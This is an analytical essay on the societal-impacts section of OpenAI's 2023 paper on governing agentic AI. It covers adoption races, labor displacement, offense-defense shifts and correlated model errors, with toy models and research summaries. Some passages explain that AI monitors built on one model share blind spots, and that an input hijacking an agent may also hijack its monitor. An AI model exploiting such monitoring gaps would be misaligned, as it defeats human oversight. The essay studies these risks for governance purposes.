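# Indirect societal impacts in OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic AI

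## The 2023 paper and its case for policy beyond single deployments

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human supervision. In December 2023, when such programs were still clumsy, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper with sixteen authors, including Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage as leads. Most of the paper concerns what can go wrong when one agent does one job for one user. Section 5, which takes up less than three pages near the end, covers four effects that agents may have on society once many are in use: races to adopt agents before anyone has checked them properly, the displacement of workers, shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders, and failures that affect many systems at once.

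"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree rather than dividing agents from other software. It has four components: how difficult and varied a system's goals are, how complex an environment it can achieve them in, how well it handles the unexpected, and how far it can proceed without human intervention. A car that drives itself under certain conditions is more agentic than one that needs a hand on the wheel throughout. Agenticness does not imply consciousness or a human-like manner. According to the paper, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Because agenticness comes in degrees, the effects described in Section 5 would not begin at a particular threshold, but would probably increase gradually as systems improve and spread.

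### A plan for single agents

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties involved in building and using an agent. The model developer trains the underlying model. The system deployer builds and runs the product that uses the model, connects the model to tools and gives users an interface. The user starts the agent and sets its goal. A company may play several roles or share a role with other companies. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI develops the model, OpenAI and an outside app maker share the deployer's role, and the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

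"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" uses an example to show why it matters to distinguish the developer, the deployer and the user. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let a system with a poor record make purchases. Since each of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and nobody has a strong reason to fix the problem.

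Shavit and colleagues want developers, deployers and users to agree in advance on what a prudent party in each role does. After an accident, a court or an insurer could then ask who fell short and whether that failure allowed the harm. Knowing this could happen gives everyone a reason to take care beforehand. Shavit and colleagues also want at least one human entity, meaning a person or a legal body such as a company, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. In the talk *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, Shavit (2024) described a real case in which an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount. The passenger sued, and the judge rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible.

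Section 4 of the paper offers seven practices as a first draft of these duties: testing whether the agent suits the task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for the risky ones, giving it cautious default behavior, making its reasoning and actions legible to the user, having a second AI system monitor it, making it traceable to someone responsible, and keeping the ability to shut it down. The list leaves out protecting agents against hijacking, and the authors state that the practices alone cannot fully mitigate the risks of even the systems of 2023. They mention regulation, insurance contracts and the courts' standards of care as possible legal forms for the duties, but don't say which should be used.

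### Harm without a party at fault

The paper distinguishes the direct impacts of individual agentic systems from indirect impacts, which "result collectively from the usage of many different AI systems" and from society's reaction to that usage. Its introduction acknowledges that a focus on individual harms may not be able to address indirect impacts. For example, if every developer, deployer and user of a bookkeeping agent followed all seven practices and the agents worked as intended, half the bookkeepers in a country could still lose their jobs. No party would have fallen short, and better conduct by any one firm would not have changed the outcome much, because its competitors would have kept using the agents.

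The idea comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), whom the paper cites. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, they objected to the habit of sorting all AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is a system behaving in a way that no one intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse is a person using a system for an unethical purpose. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and to a single person or system that could have prevented it by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act. Its starting assumption is that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if any one actor behaved differently.

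The paper's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped cause the First World War and widen it.

Existing structures also influence how AI systems behave. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that an apparent accident can have a structural cause.

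Much of Section 5 already appears in the 2019 essay. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention labor displacement, the worry that AI will strengthen cyberattack more than defense, and the pressure on rivals to accept unsafe systems for the sake of speed. Only correlated failure has no counterpart there. There is also a personal link, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe thank Brundage for his input and OpenAI for institutional support. The 2023 authors added a focus on a particular technology, the agent, and a claim about why it matters.

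Shavit and colleagues call agenticness an "impact multiplier". As it increases, they expect the effects of AI in general to become more frequent and more pronounced, and to arrive sooner. They reason that many of the effects people expect from AI require systems that can act without constant supervision. A program that only answers questions can advise a bookkeeper, while one that can open the files, post the entries and chase the missing invoices might replace one. They make this argument in their section on benefits and offer no measurements to support it. Part of it is true almost by definition, because they treat agenticness as a precondition for some of the effects it is supposed to multiply. Still, the logic applies to harms as much as to benefits. It implies that the four effects are effects of AI, or of automation more broadly, that agents could make larger and faster.

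Single-agent practices and society-wide effects also overlap more than the paper's layout suggests. In the discussion of automatic monitoring in Section 4, the authors worry that deployers in competitive markets will cut back on monitoring to undercut each other on price, as in an adoption race. They also worry that a malicious input that hijacks an agent may hijack the AI system monitoring it, which would be a small-scale correlated failure. Structural problems can therefore weaken the practices meant to keep single agents safe, which seems to me the best reason to read the two sections together.

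### What the authors proposed for the four effects

Shavit and colleagues say the four effects are likely to require "active mitigation by society". The practices for developers, deployers and users may address them "at least in part", but a full answer will likely need strategies beyond the paper's own proposals, including industry-wide collaboration and society-wide mitigation. Some of these strategies might apply to one domain or one risk, while others might place general requirements on the use of certain types of agent. Shavit and colleagues do not specify which types, or who would impose the requirements.

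Beyond this general statement, the specific remedies are few.

| Effect | Remedy in Section 5 | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption races | None of its own | No one named |
| Labor displacement and uneven adoption | Active policy measures to share the benefits broadly | No one named |
| Shifting offense-defense balances | Watching for assumptions that no longer hold, and responding quickly, for instance through differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to those that help attackers) | "Actors", not further specified |
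| Correlated failures | Visibility and monitoring across the whole population of agents; fallbacks that survive many failures at once | Policymakers and "the AI ecosystem", for the fallbacks |

The remedies in the right-hand column are odd for a paper whose main idea is that someone in particular should be responsible. Part of the difficulty is that when no single party causes an effect, it is not obvious who should fix it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had gone a little further. They wrote that collective norms work only if the parties broadly agree on what the problem is and which conduct to rule out, and if someone can detect violations and credibly punish them. The table doesn't specify these things for any of its remedies.

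A second gap is that Section 5, on indirect impacts, has no list of open questions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* lists 35 such questions under the seven practices in Section 4, from two on traceability to eight on shutting agents down, and many are specific enough to serve as the title of a research project. Similar questions for Section 5 are easy to think of, such as how anyone would notice that a balance between attack and defense had shifted, and how soon, or how many agents would have to fail together before a company's human staff could no longer take over. The paper describes the practices as its primary contribution, so the imbalance is no oversight, but it left researchers who wanted to work on the indirect effects with much less guidance.

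### Grants, a talk and later funding

OpenAI launched a grant program alongside the paper. In its call for proposals, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), it offered between $10,000 and $100,000 for projects of three to eight months. Applications were open from December 14, 2023 to January 20, 2024, and OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on February 9. The areas of interest follow the paper's seven practices in turn, and the last item lists all four indirect effects as topics for research, along with how to prepare for them. OpenAI also said it preferred "actionable solutions" that could influence the immediate development of agents, for example within the next 12 months.

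Eight months is hardly enough time to study some slow social effects. A project that began in February 2024 and ran for the full term would have ended in October, when agents had barely entered ordinary workplaces, so a study of displaced workers would have had very little displacement to observe. A grantee could have surveyed firms or workers once, as a baseline, but the money would have run out before a second survey could show any change. Adoption races pose a similar problem because they unfold over the years an industry takes to adopt a technology.

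Correlated failure is a better fit, because researchers can run the same attack against several models in a laboratory, and a developer may be able to use the result within months. Theoretical work on any of the four effects could also have fitted the schedule. The preference for results that bear on the immediate development of agents is perhaps the more serious constraint, since it favors problems that a developer can solve, and the remedies for indirect effects depend largely on other people.

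OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the recipients. Shavit said in his talk, which OpenAI posted in April 2024, that a colleague named Rosie had led the program and that it had allocated "a whole bunch of large grants", but he named no grantees. OpenAI's nonprofit parent itemized 22 grants in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Fourteen went to "superalignment", OpenAI's program on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and none of the grant labels mentions agents. Another OpenAI entity may have paid for the agent research, so the return may not include those grants. It is unknown whether any of the money funded work on the indirect effects.

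Shavit spent nearly all of his talk on accountability and the seven practices, which suggests they were his priorities. He mentioned "systemic problems that don't have to do with any one actor's actions" only at the end, and his one example was of many people using the same agent, which then fails everywhere in response to the same event. When an audience member asked how anyone would enforce the practices, he replied that the market might help, because users complain about an agent that botches its tasks and the company loses business. This is plausible for a mistake like the plane ticket to Japan, but much less so for indirect effects, which largely harm people who never used the agent and whose complaints the seller has little commercial reason to heed.

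More than two years later, OpenAI paid for outside policy work again. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on August 17, announced $1 million for 14 projects by independent organizations, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to another $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. More than 400 people and organizations had responded to the call for applications. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. The call, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), required applicants to develop, evaluate or challenge proposals from a policy paper that OpenAI had published in April 2026, rather than from the 2023 paper.

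Six of the 14 projects deal with work, taxes or the sharing of economic gains. The Progressive Policy Institute, for example, will design a "livelihood insurance" that pays out when an entire occupation changes, and a joint commission of the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will connect indicators of disruption to policy responses. The 2023 paper called for this kind of active policy on labor displacement. The other effects it discussed get much less attention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's project, on sharing information about AI and biological risks across borders, touches on the balance between attack and defense. The Institute for Security and Technology will write a scheme for classifying and escalating incidents. This resembles the monitoring that the paper recommended for correlated failures, although the scheme is about AI systems that improve themselves without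 control. No project focuses mainly on adoption races or correlated failures. The work will last six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027. Six months may well be enough to design an insurance scheme, because that does not require watching a labor market change.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is giving larger sums. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent. The Foundation now regards this as "only one part of the puzzle". At the time, it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what Zaremba calls AI resilience, and it runs a separate program on jobs. One of the four initial areas is help for cyberdefenders who cannot afford to keep up with AI-assisted attackers, which is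 close to the differential technological development in the 2023 paper. Zaremba thanks Shavit, among others.

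## The theory behind the four effects

Shavit and colleagues argue for the four effects mostly by example. They describe three hypothetical cases, involving coding agents, automated cyberattacks and a loan chatbot, with hardly any numbers. The small numerical models below help show what each argument depends on. Their payoffs, hours and volumes are illustrative and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

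### Adoption races

Agents may give firms or governments an edge over their competitors. According to Shavit and colleagues, the danger is that some agents succeed at a task on average but fail in rare, important cases, and a competitor in a hurry can miss or ignore these failures. In their example, coding agents write software very quickly but occasionally introduce serious security flaws. A software company suspects that a rival is using these agents without human supervision to build features faster. Fearing for its market share, it does the same. Every firm's code ends up open to attack, although each firm would have preferred to go slower.

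A game between two firms has the same structure. Each firm either vets its agents before relying on them or skips the vetting. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B vets | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A vets | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Firm A skips | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

Firm A earns more by skipping vetting whether Firm B vets (14 rather than 10) or skips (6 rather than 4). B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 6 each, though they would earn 10 each if both vetted. If a court or regulator imposes a penalty of 5 on any firm that skips, skipping earns less than vetting whether the other firm vets (9 rather than 10) or skips (1 rather than 4), so both firms vet and neither pays the penalty. A smaller penalty might not be enough. With a penalty of 3, skipping would still earn more if the other firm vets (11 rather than 10) but less if it skips (3 rather than 4), so one firm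 would probably vet while the other skipped.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyzes this kind of game for companies that develop AI rather than firms that adopt it. It identifies five conditions that favor cooperation: trust that the other side will cooperate, a large gain if both do, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a large loss if nobody cooperates. In the table above, trust alone isn't enough, because A would skip vetting even if it were certain that B would vet. But if exploiting a careful rival earned 9 instead of 14, A would do better to vet whenever it thought the chance of B vetting was above two-thirds.

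Liability can supply the penalty. A 1% chance of paying 500 in damages has the same expected cost as a fine of 5, provided the firm can pay 500. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes whose costs exceed what they could ever pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing toward artificial general intelligence. In the model, the pressure to deploy at an expected loss disappears once each developer's liability matches the loss that ruin would cause both. Courts may also struggle to connect a harm to a defendant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, without significant changes to liability law, developers would probably escape liability for various harms that arise from many agents together, because causation is so hard to attribute. A general rule that requires vetting avoids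 the problem of attribution, since a regulator can enforce it before any harm occurs.

The two-firm game assumes that moving faster gives a firm an advantage and that the firms choose only once. Askell and colleagues question both assumptions, so they present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the first ones because they can learn from the front-runner, and companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats. A firm that adopts coding agents a year late could learn from other firms' breaches. Retaliation is harder because a firm has to know what its rival is doing, and the company in the example only suspects that its rival has dropped supervision.

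Competition may even increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The provider might invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its investment. If this holds for coding agents, the model developer is more likely to underinvest than the software companies are. This result is a serious objection to the two-firm game, but firms that invest more than is best for the industry may still invest less than is best for the public. Customers can also reward only the safety they can observe.

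Rare failures are difficult to observe. If an agent introduces a serious flaw in one task out of 1,000, a trial of 300 tasks will miss it about 74% of the time. A firm would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Uneven abilities also make testing harder. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems did well at some difficult tasks yet failed at simpler ones, such as recovering from basic errors in long workflows. A firm therefore cannot assume that an agent that passes a hard test will handle easier cases.

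Rare harm can also keep a race going. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two developers face a common risk of disaster. Low risk sustains perpetual racing, while high risk rules it out. Adopters may behave similarly, since buyers avoid an agent that fails every day but not one that fails once a year. The delay before the harm matters too. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from earlier work by Domingos and Han, two unsafe companies earn 2.0 each per round and two safe ones earn 1.0. The drawback of being unsafe is a risk that builds up over the rounds, so a company that looked only at its latest results would see no dilemma.

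### Labor displacement and uneven adoption

Earlier AI systems do well at some routine work. Shavit and colleagues expect agents to widen what counts as routine, because agents can adapt to unexpected conditions, gather context and adjust to a user's preferences. Some workers could lose their jobs, while others could keep theirs but find their skills less rare and their position less secure.

If an agent takes over 24 of a bookkeeper's 40 weekly hours, the same output needs only 16 hours of human work, so output per worker rises to 2.5 times its previous level. Employment stays level only if customers buy 2.5 times as much bookkeeping. If they buy 1.5 times as much, the number of bookkeepers falls by 40%, and if they buy three times as much, it grows by 20%. Lower prices will create some of that demand. If labor is the only cost and firms pass on all of the savings, the price falls by 60%,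 and jobs hold steady as long as customers spend the same total as before. Such a large increase in demand is hard to imagine for bookkeeping, since a business needs its accounts done only once, but easier to imagine for software.

The calculation assumes that the agent works its 24 hours without human attention. If someone has to spend 8 hours checking the work, output per worker rises only about 1.7 times, and when demand grows 50%, jobs fall by 10% instead of 40%. Firms in an adoption race would cut this checking, so a race could also speed up displacement.

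The bookkeeper's pay depends on which tasks the agent takes over. If it takes the tasks that required training, many more people can do the remaining 16 hours of work, and the bookkeeper loses bargaining power even if the job still exists. If it takes over data entry and leaves the difficult judgments, the bookkeeper's skills may become more valuable.

The model's main weakness is that it holds the job's list of tasks fixed. A bookkeeper with 24 free hours might start advising clients, which the model does not count. The 2023 paper allows for such changes, suggesting that agents might improve education and help workers move into new jobs. In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the overall effect of AI automation on the labor force unclear. The model shows how much demand must grow to save the existing jobs, but it does not predict whether demand will grow that much or what other work may appear.

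Shavit and colleagues are also undecided about which firms will benefit. Small firms could gain expertise they could never afford to hire. Large firms can pay to run more agents and may own data for training their own. Even similar firms may fare differently, depending on which of the agents' abilities become reliable first. People without digital skills, access to technology or a say in how developers design agents could fall behind. But agents could also narrow the gap, much as smartphones brought the internet to people who had lacked it, though some gaps in access remain.

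### Shifting offense-defense balances

Companies rely on people to watch for cyberattacks and respond to them. Shavit and colleagues point out that this works only because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. In their hypothetical case, agents take over much of the attackers' work but monitoring is much harder to automate, so attacks multiply and defense becomes less viable. If agents instead make monitoring and response cheaper than new attacks, defense becomes easier.

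Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day against a group of companies whose staff can review 1,200.

| Case | Attempts per day | Reviews possible per day | Attempts without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Attackers automate more | 10,000 | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| Defenders automate more | 2,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Both automate equally | 10,000 | 12,000 | 0 |

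When attackers automate more, the defenders review twice as many attempts as before but still miss 76% of them. The damage depends on the ratio of attacks to review capacity, so a tenfold increase in attacks does no damage in the last case, where review capacity has grown just as fast.

Counting attempts exaggerates the problem if many of them are copies. One software update can block 10,000 identical attacks without anyone reviewing them, and defenders can use agents to find flaws before attackers do. The model fits best when each attack is different enough to need its own response. Agents could make such attacks easy to produce, for example by writing a different fraudulent message for each victim.

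The 2023 paper adds in a footnote that agents are a new target for attackers, with vulnerabilities that need securing. A company that buys monitoring agents can do more reviews per day, but it also has more software for attackers to break into, so the gain in the third case of the table is smaller than it looks.

Shavit and colleagues say the net effect in a particular domain is very difficult to predict. They are confident only that some processes will be much easier to automate than others, and that many balances may therefore shift. This position is cautious, but it is compatible with almost any outcome, including one in which defenders win.

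### Correlated failures

Shavit and colleagues give several reasons why many AI systems may fail at the same time or in the same way. Developers train systems on similar data with similar algorithms, which is known as algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmland where a single disease can destroy the only crop. Systems also share power supplies and internet connections. Errors can also spread between agents, because agents influence what other agents read and may communicate with them directly.

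In the paper's example, a company's loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, and a small staff handles those cases. A rare fault that stops every chatbot would halt loan approval. Suppose the company receives 10,000 applications a day. If the failures are independent, there are about 100 a day, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a staff that can handle 150 a day will almost never fall behind. If the chatbots instead work perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and fail completely on the other, the average is still 100 failures a day, but on the bad day the same staff leaves 9,850 applications unprocessed.

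A manager who sees only the average cannot tell these two patterns apart. There is also a 60% chance that the first 50 days will pass without a total failure, so paying for extra staff would be hard to justify, as Shavit and colleagues note.

If the chatbots recover overnight and work through the backlog, the applicants lose a day. Otherwise, the staff needs another 66 days to clear it. Correlated failures do more damage where people cannot wait, as in an emergency service, or where the systems keep running and give wrong answers that nobody notices.

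Over time, the staff may lose the skills to take over. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, modeled this problem in a financial market where investors choose between AI and human judgment. As career pressure to use AI rises, the market tips suddenly into monoculture. Human judgment then deteriorates from disuse, so the pressure must fall well below the original tipping point before investors switch back.

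#### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

Monoculture can do harm even when no system malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose the algorithm ranks candidate A first and C second. If both firms use it, they hire A and C. If one firm instead uses an evaluator who prefers B, they may hire A and B, which is better if the algorithm underrated B.

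Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each of two firms will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used people. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate method. Each firm ignores that switching to the algorithm makes it a stronger competitor for the other. This has the same structure as the adoption race, except that here the firms have chosen the more accurate tool and neither has been careless.

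The theorem does not give the size of the loss. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that in a more general version of the model, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best achievable total when each firm chooses its own source of advice. (Robert Kleinberg wrote this paper; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier one.) This holds if the rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues call the answer "rather reassuring", though it still allows a loss of up to half.

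Raghavan has since defended monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which rejects the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people remain jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. An applicant ranked second at one firm may be the best one left for the next. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm gives people less control over their prospects, because a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work.

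Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. Their answer is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgments of many algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble made the best hires, firms with separate algorithms did nearly as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. They admit that an ensemble may be impractical, since someone would have to collect the separate judgments. They concede that a shared algorithm can stop people from trying options that it underrated early on, although many online platforms reduce this problem by deliberately experimenting.

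This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture always makes hiring worse, but it is weaker when applied to the loan chatbot. The argument about exclusion depends on there being a fixed number of jobs that somebody will fill, whereas a total failure leaves every loan application waiting. If every lender used the same ensemble, none of them could process applications when it broke.

### Defenders with a shared blind spot

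In the attack-volume model, defenders who could review 12,000 attempts a day seemed safe. That assumes that the reviews catch what they should. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a group of AI monitors built on the same underlying model, which all tend to misread the same kind of signal. The authors work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the average reading of N monitors has variance

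σ² × [(1 − r)/N + r].

As N grows, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same. If σ² is 1 and r is 0.2, the variance is 0.28 with ten monitors and 0.208 with a hundred. Five fully independent monitors would bring it to 0.2. More copies of one model therefore add little in cases the model misses, and an attack that gets past one monitor may well get past all 12,000 reviews. Monitors built on different models help only to the extent that their errors differ. Nagaraj and Lee do not estimate r for real systems, and all their numbers are illustrative.

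In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, an attacker divides a fixed effort between a channel that defenders can monitor and one that they cannot. As spending on detection rises from 0 to 4 in the model's units, the share of effort on the hidden channel rises from 14% to nearly 100%, and the harm done through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection pushes attackers toward the most dangerous targets. Yet total harm across both channels falls from about 1.08 to 0.40, so more detection is still worthwhile in this example unless harm through the hidden channel is much worse than harm through the monitored one. They think it is, because they assume it is irreversible.

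Nagaraj and Lee therefore put prevention first, for example by denying an agent the authority to make a dangerous payment. Firms will spend too little on prevention, because each counts the damage that spreads back to itself but ignores the damage it passes on to others. Agreements between firms would not help, since each firm's best choice in the model is the same whatever the others do. A mandatory minimum level of prevention would help, and in a simulated network of 200 firms it reduced expected harm by 39%. The case for prevention over monitoring is partly built into the model, which assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. In practice, a bank can hold a large payment until a person confirms it, but they count such a check as prevention.

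## What experiments and surveys have found

Nagaraj and Lee's formula shows that extra AI monitors add little when their errors are strongly correlated. It does not give the strength of that correlation in real systems, which researchers can measure by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models, the type of AI that most agents run on. They took answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the one from Stanford's HELM project covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 resumes against each of 30 job descriptions.

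Two good models agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. A HELM question has three wrong answers, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. The models matched 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

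Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more. Accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had built them. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions that both miss. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they do so on about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. A firm that buys from two suppliers may therefore get less protection against errors as both suppliers' models improve. It may also have trouble telling which models are alike. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

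Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because exam writers include plausible wrong answers, which will attract many models just as they attract many students. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, because two models that both gave the correct answer would count as sharing an error. This could explain part of the high agreement among accurate models.

Shavit and colleagues recommended using one model to check another that is acting as an agent, but the check can miss errors that both models make. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of shared errors by grading models against the answers of a reference model. This overrated models less accurate than the reference model, because the mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. Scores were sometimes especially inflated for models from the same company as the reference model.

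They also simulated 20 firms that rank the same applicants for the same job and each interview the top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If they all used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, the share was around 20%. Not all of these rejections are due to monoculture, since 20 careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

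### Forecasts by three models

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of a faulty answer key, because actual events determine the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

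The events had already happened, so the models' training data might have included some of them. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models gave the correct answer with near certainty. Removing these questions hardly changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78.

The choice of measure probably inflates these numbers. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical, even though they shared only a lack of knowledge and no misconception. Spiro notes that correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the people who answered these questions.

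Correlated models would do more damage if people copied them. Spiro tested for copying with 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, comparing the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from before that month with those from February 2023 onward. The crowd moved toward the models' answers, but it also moved toward the truth. After adjusting for the movement toward the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 0.2 percentage points toward the models for every ten points between them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points toward them.

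This is weak evidence that people were not influenced. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and it covered little more than ChatGPT's first two months. Metaculus forecasters also had less reason than most people to defer to AI, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models'.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

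In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against an automated market maker on which of two answers to a question was true. Each copy started with $100, saw the current price of an answer and bet if its confidence was higher than the price. A copy that was 90% sure of an answer priced at 60% would spend 30% of its money. Copies that did well had more to bet on later questions, so they had more influence on the market price.

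Ten copies trading together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. This difference is within the market's 5.2-point margin of error, so the experiment does not show that ten copies are worse than one, but they were not noticeably better either. In further trials with 5 to 40 copies, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%.

Begin and colleagues explain this with the effective number of independent agents. If N agents have errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the group is worth

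N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent agents. This is Nagaraj and Lee's variance formula rearranged: the average of the correlated readings is as precise as the average of that many independent ones. For ten copies of the model Mistral 7B, ρ was 0.833. The denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.833, or about 8.5, so the ten copies count as about 1.18 agents. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.20 here.

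| Group | ρ | Worth of ten agents | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Mistral 7B | 0.833 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Copies of GLM-4 9B | 0.682 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.614 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.588 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| Different models | 0.396 | 2.19 | 2.53 |

These correlations come from separate runs without a market. Llama's correlation was higher in the market, at 0.70, perhaps because each copy could see the price that earlier bets had set. The formula weights all agents equally, but a market gives richer agents more weight, so Begin and colleagues use the formula only as an approximation. By the same formula, Spiro's three forecasting models would also count as about 1.18 models.

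The researchers trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers a developer has marked as better. They compared Tulu 3 models from before and after this stage. In the smaller model, ρ rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and in the larger one from 0.47 to 0.75. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, which gives developers a strong reason to keep the stage. Some of the increase in ρ may only mean that training made the models more consistent, since copies of a model that always gives the same answer have a ρ of 1 however good the answer is.

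Adding randomness involves the same trade-off. At a high setting, ten copies of Llama were equivalent to 3.4 independent agents, but each copy's accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, worked better, reducing ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy. Letting agents debate may also help. Debate produced 74.0% accuracy when one of ten copies had instructions to mislead the others, and 44.0% when nine did.

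All these results come from questions about common misconceptions, which models trained on similar text are especially likely to get wrong together. Deployed agents read different documents and follow different instructions, which could make their errors less correlated than in these tests. Question-and-answer tests also cannot measure the effect of a power or internet outage that stops many agents at once.

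### Similarity by habit and by choice

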